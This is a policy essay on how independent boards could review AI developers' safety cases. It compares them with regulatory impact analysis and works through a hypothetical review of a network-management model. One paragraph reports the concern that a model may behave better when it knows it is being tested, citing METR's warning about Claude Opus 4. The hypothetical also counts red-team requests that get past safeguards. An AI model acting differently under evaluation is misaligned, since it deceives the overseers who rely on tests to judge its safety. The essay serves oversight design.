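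The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would use private verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. This is a serious gap because a verifier could have many smaller doubts about a model, none amounting to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the model would still be released without a decision.

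### Where the comparison with impact analyses fails

No government has run any of these five schemes for long enough to measure its results, so the case for or against them rests largely on analogy with regulatory impact analysis. The analogy is strongest for incentives, because developers and ministries both assess projects they want to go ahead.

A ministry and its reviewer usually answer to the same government, which can settle their disputes, but an AI developer and a voluntary board have no common superior. Courts and freedom of information laws also reach public agencies more easily than private companies. And a government that overrules its reviewer can claim a mandate from voters, while a developer's chief executive answers to directors and shareholders, even though many of the people at risk never bought the product. By this reasoning, developers should have less freedom than governments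 to override a review.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for reviewing AI safety cases than for reviewing regulatory impact analyses. An official can usually publish the cost of a carbon monoxide alarm without harming anyone, but a safety case may describe how a model works, how to get around its safeguards or when the company plans to release it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found outside parties had caused 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one example, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data.

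Reviewers can reduce this danger by reading sensitive files on the company's premises and recording who opened each one. The public will still see less than it sees of an impact analysis, as the redactions in METR's November review showed.

AI models also change faster than the rules OIRA reviews. OIRA's reviews took an average of 78 days in 2025, for rules that may stay in force for decades. Anthropic released two newer models before METR's review of its July models appeared, and Ball notes that some developers change their models almost every week. If each change needed a full review, the board would spend its time on small updates or miss them. Brundage and colleagues suggest regular reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and a new review of a model after a major change. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them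 stopped being true.

The size of the possible harm also changes what a reviewer can check. When a test produces no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 300 attempts without a failure support a claim that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. To support a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million in the same way, the board would need 30 million years without a catastrophe. It therefore has to rely on arguments about how a catastrophe could happen and test the separate steps, some of which may fail together.

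An AI model, unlike a gas boiler, may behave better when it knows it is being tested. METR warned that this might have happened with Claude Opus 4. If it does happen, 30,000 tests could be as misleading as 300. A board would therefore need evidence from ordinary use. It could perhaps start with a limited release and check the developer's monitoring records before a wider one.

Reviewers of impact analyses also have a settled method, which AI testers lack. Clark can tell every agency to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, and then check that it did, even though economists argue about the rates. METR and Anthropic looked at similar evidence and disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had passed a warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. A board's members will have to use more judgement than OIRA's staff do, so it matters more who appoints them.

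### Whether safety cases suit AI at all

Some of these problems count against safety cases themselves, whoever reviews them. Engineers developed safety cases for plants and vehicles whose parts they understand and whose failures they have recorded for decades. AI developers lack both that understanding and that record. Ball compares the complexity of current models to that of biological systems and doubts that anyone will ever control these models perfectly. He also thinks regulators should oversee the company rather than the individual model, which changes too often to regulate well. On this view, a polished argument about one version of one model could give people unwarranted confidence.

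Part of this objection is an argument for better safety cases. A case can cover the company's monitoring and procedures, as Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind's to, and it can expire after six months. Even a weak case can help a reviewer. Barrett and colleagues found gaps that a table of test scores would have hidden.

The rest is harder to answer. If nobody can yet show that the most capable models are safe, an honest board would have to fail all of them. Developers would then ignore the board or press it to lower its standard, and the board might give in to stay relevant.

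One option is to judge each claim separately and let a developer with a partly convincing case release its model to fewer people. Another is to publish only the reviewers' doubts, without an overall verdict. There is little evidence that either would work, and Buhl and colleagues found little evidence that safety cases work even in older industries. For now, though, safety cases are more useful to reviewers than the lists of tests that developers would otherwise publish.

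### One safety case before an invented board

The following example combines the better-supported practices. A regulator appoints a board of five people for a single five-year term, and a levy on all large developers pays for it, so no developer can dismiss the board or cut its budget. The board cannot veto a release, but after two negative verdicts a developer may go ahead only if its chief executive signs and publishes the reasons.

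A developer plans to sell a model that manages companies' computer networks. The same abilities could help a criminal break into one. The developer's safety case concludes that the release will not make serious attacks much easier for unskilled people, and it rests on three claims:

1. The model's safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help with an attack.
2. The developer's monitoring closes at least 90% of abusive accounts within an hour of the first attempt.
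3. Both will remain true for six months, during which the developer will not give the model any new tools.

The two sides first meet on 1 March, before the tests begin. The developer plans to try 100 harmful requests. The board suggests 300, because a failure rate of 3% would still be plausible even if the system refused all 100. It also asks whether refusing 99% of harmful requests is enough, since an attacker who sends 500 would get about five through. The developer agrees to block accounts that keep trying. The board's advice binds neither side, and the board logs it so that the meeting cannot become a secret first review. The evidence for meeting early comes mainly from a small study by Ellig and Fike, which could not prove that early consultation improves analysis.

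The developer submits its case on 1 May, and the board stores the original. In the developer's tests, one request in 300 got past the safeguards. The board's own experts write 60 new requests, spend longer on each and get three through. If the safeguards blocked 99% of requests, three or more would get through in about one in 45 tests of this size, so the developer's testers probably did not try hard enough. On 15 May the board gives a negative verdict. It finds the evidence for the first claim inadequate and accepts the other two.

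The board publishes this verdict immediately but withholds the three successful requests until the developer has fixed the weakness. If the developer objects that the verdict reveals an unannounced product, the board can leave out the model's name for up to 60 days. Publishing first verdicts should give readers a better idea of quality, as the gap between Britain's first and final pass rates suggests. It is unknown whether publication leads authors to write better first drafts, and it could make developers more defensive in the early meetings.

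The developer adds a second filter and resubmits on 5 June. The board writes 300 new requests, because the developer could have designed the filter around the old ones. Nine get through, so the safeguards block about 97%. The board can't be sure they have improved, because the earlier result, three failures in 60, came from too small a sample to give a precise starting point. It gives a second negative verdict on 15 June.

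The file has taken 45 days, 24 with the board and 21 with the developer, and both figures are in the public log. The developer gets no third attempt. The European Board's record suggests that one resubmission is usually enough, though the Board may judge resubmissions somewhat more leniently because the authors made an effort.

On 18 June the chief executive decides to go ahead, but only with 200 security companies whose identity the developer has checked. She says that a rival's model can already find the same weaknesses in networks and that defenders need a tool to repair them. The board publishes its objections beside her reasons and adds that it cannot judge her claim about the rival's model because it has not seen that model.

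The rule on overriding negative verdicts is the least tested part of the procedure. The European Commission had to defend its decision in public when it overrode its Board on the due diligence law, but a company under less scrutiny might publish a vague explanation and proceed. If developers overrode most negative verdicts, the regulator would have to decide whether the review board needed a veto.

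The safety case expires on 18 December, and the board compares the case's claims with what happened. The developer has found 40 abusive accounts and closed 26 of them (65%) within an hour, well short of the 90% it had claimed. The true figure could be lower, because nobody can count the accounts that the monitoring missed. The board had accepted this claim in May, so it publishes its own mistake along with the developer's. It then asks outside graders to re-examine the evidence on monitoring in its other recent cases.

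Governments offer little guidance on this last step because few of them do it reliably. The hypothetical board can at least refuse to start reviewing the developer's next safety case until the developer explains why its monitoring was much slower than predicted.
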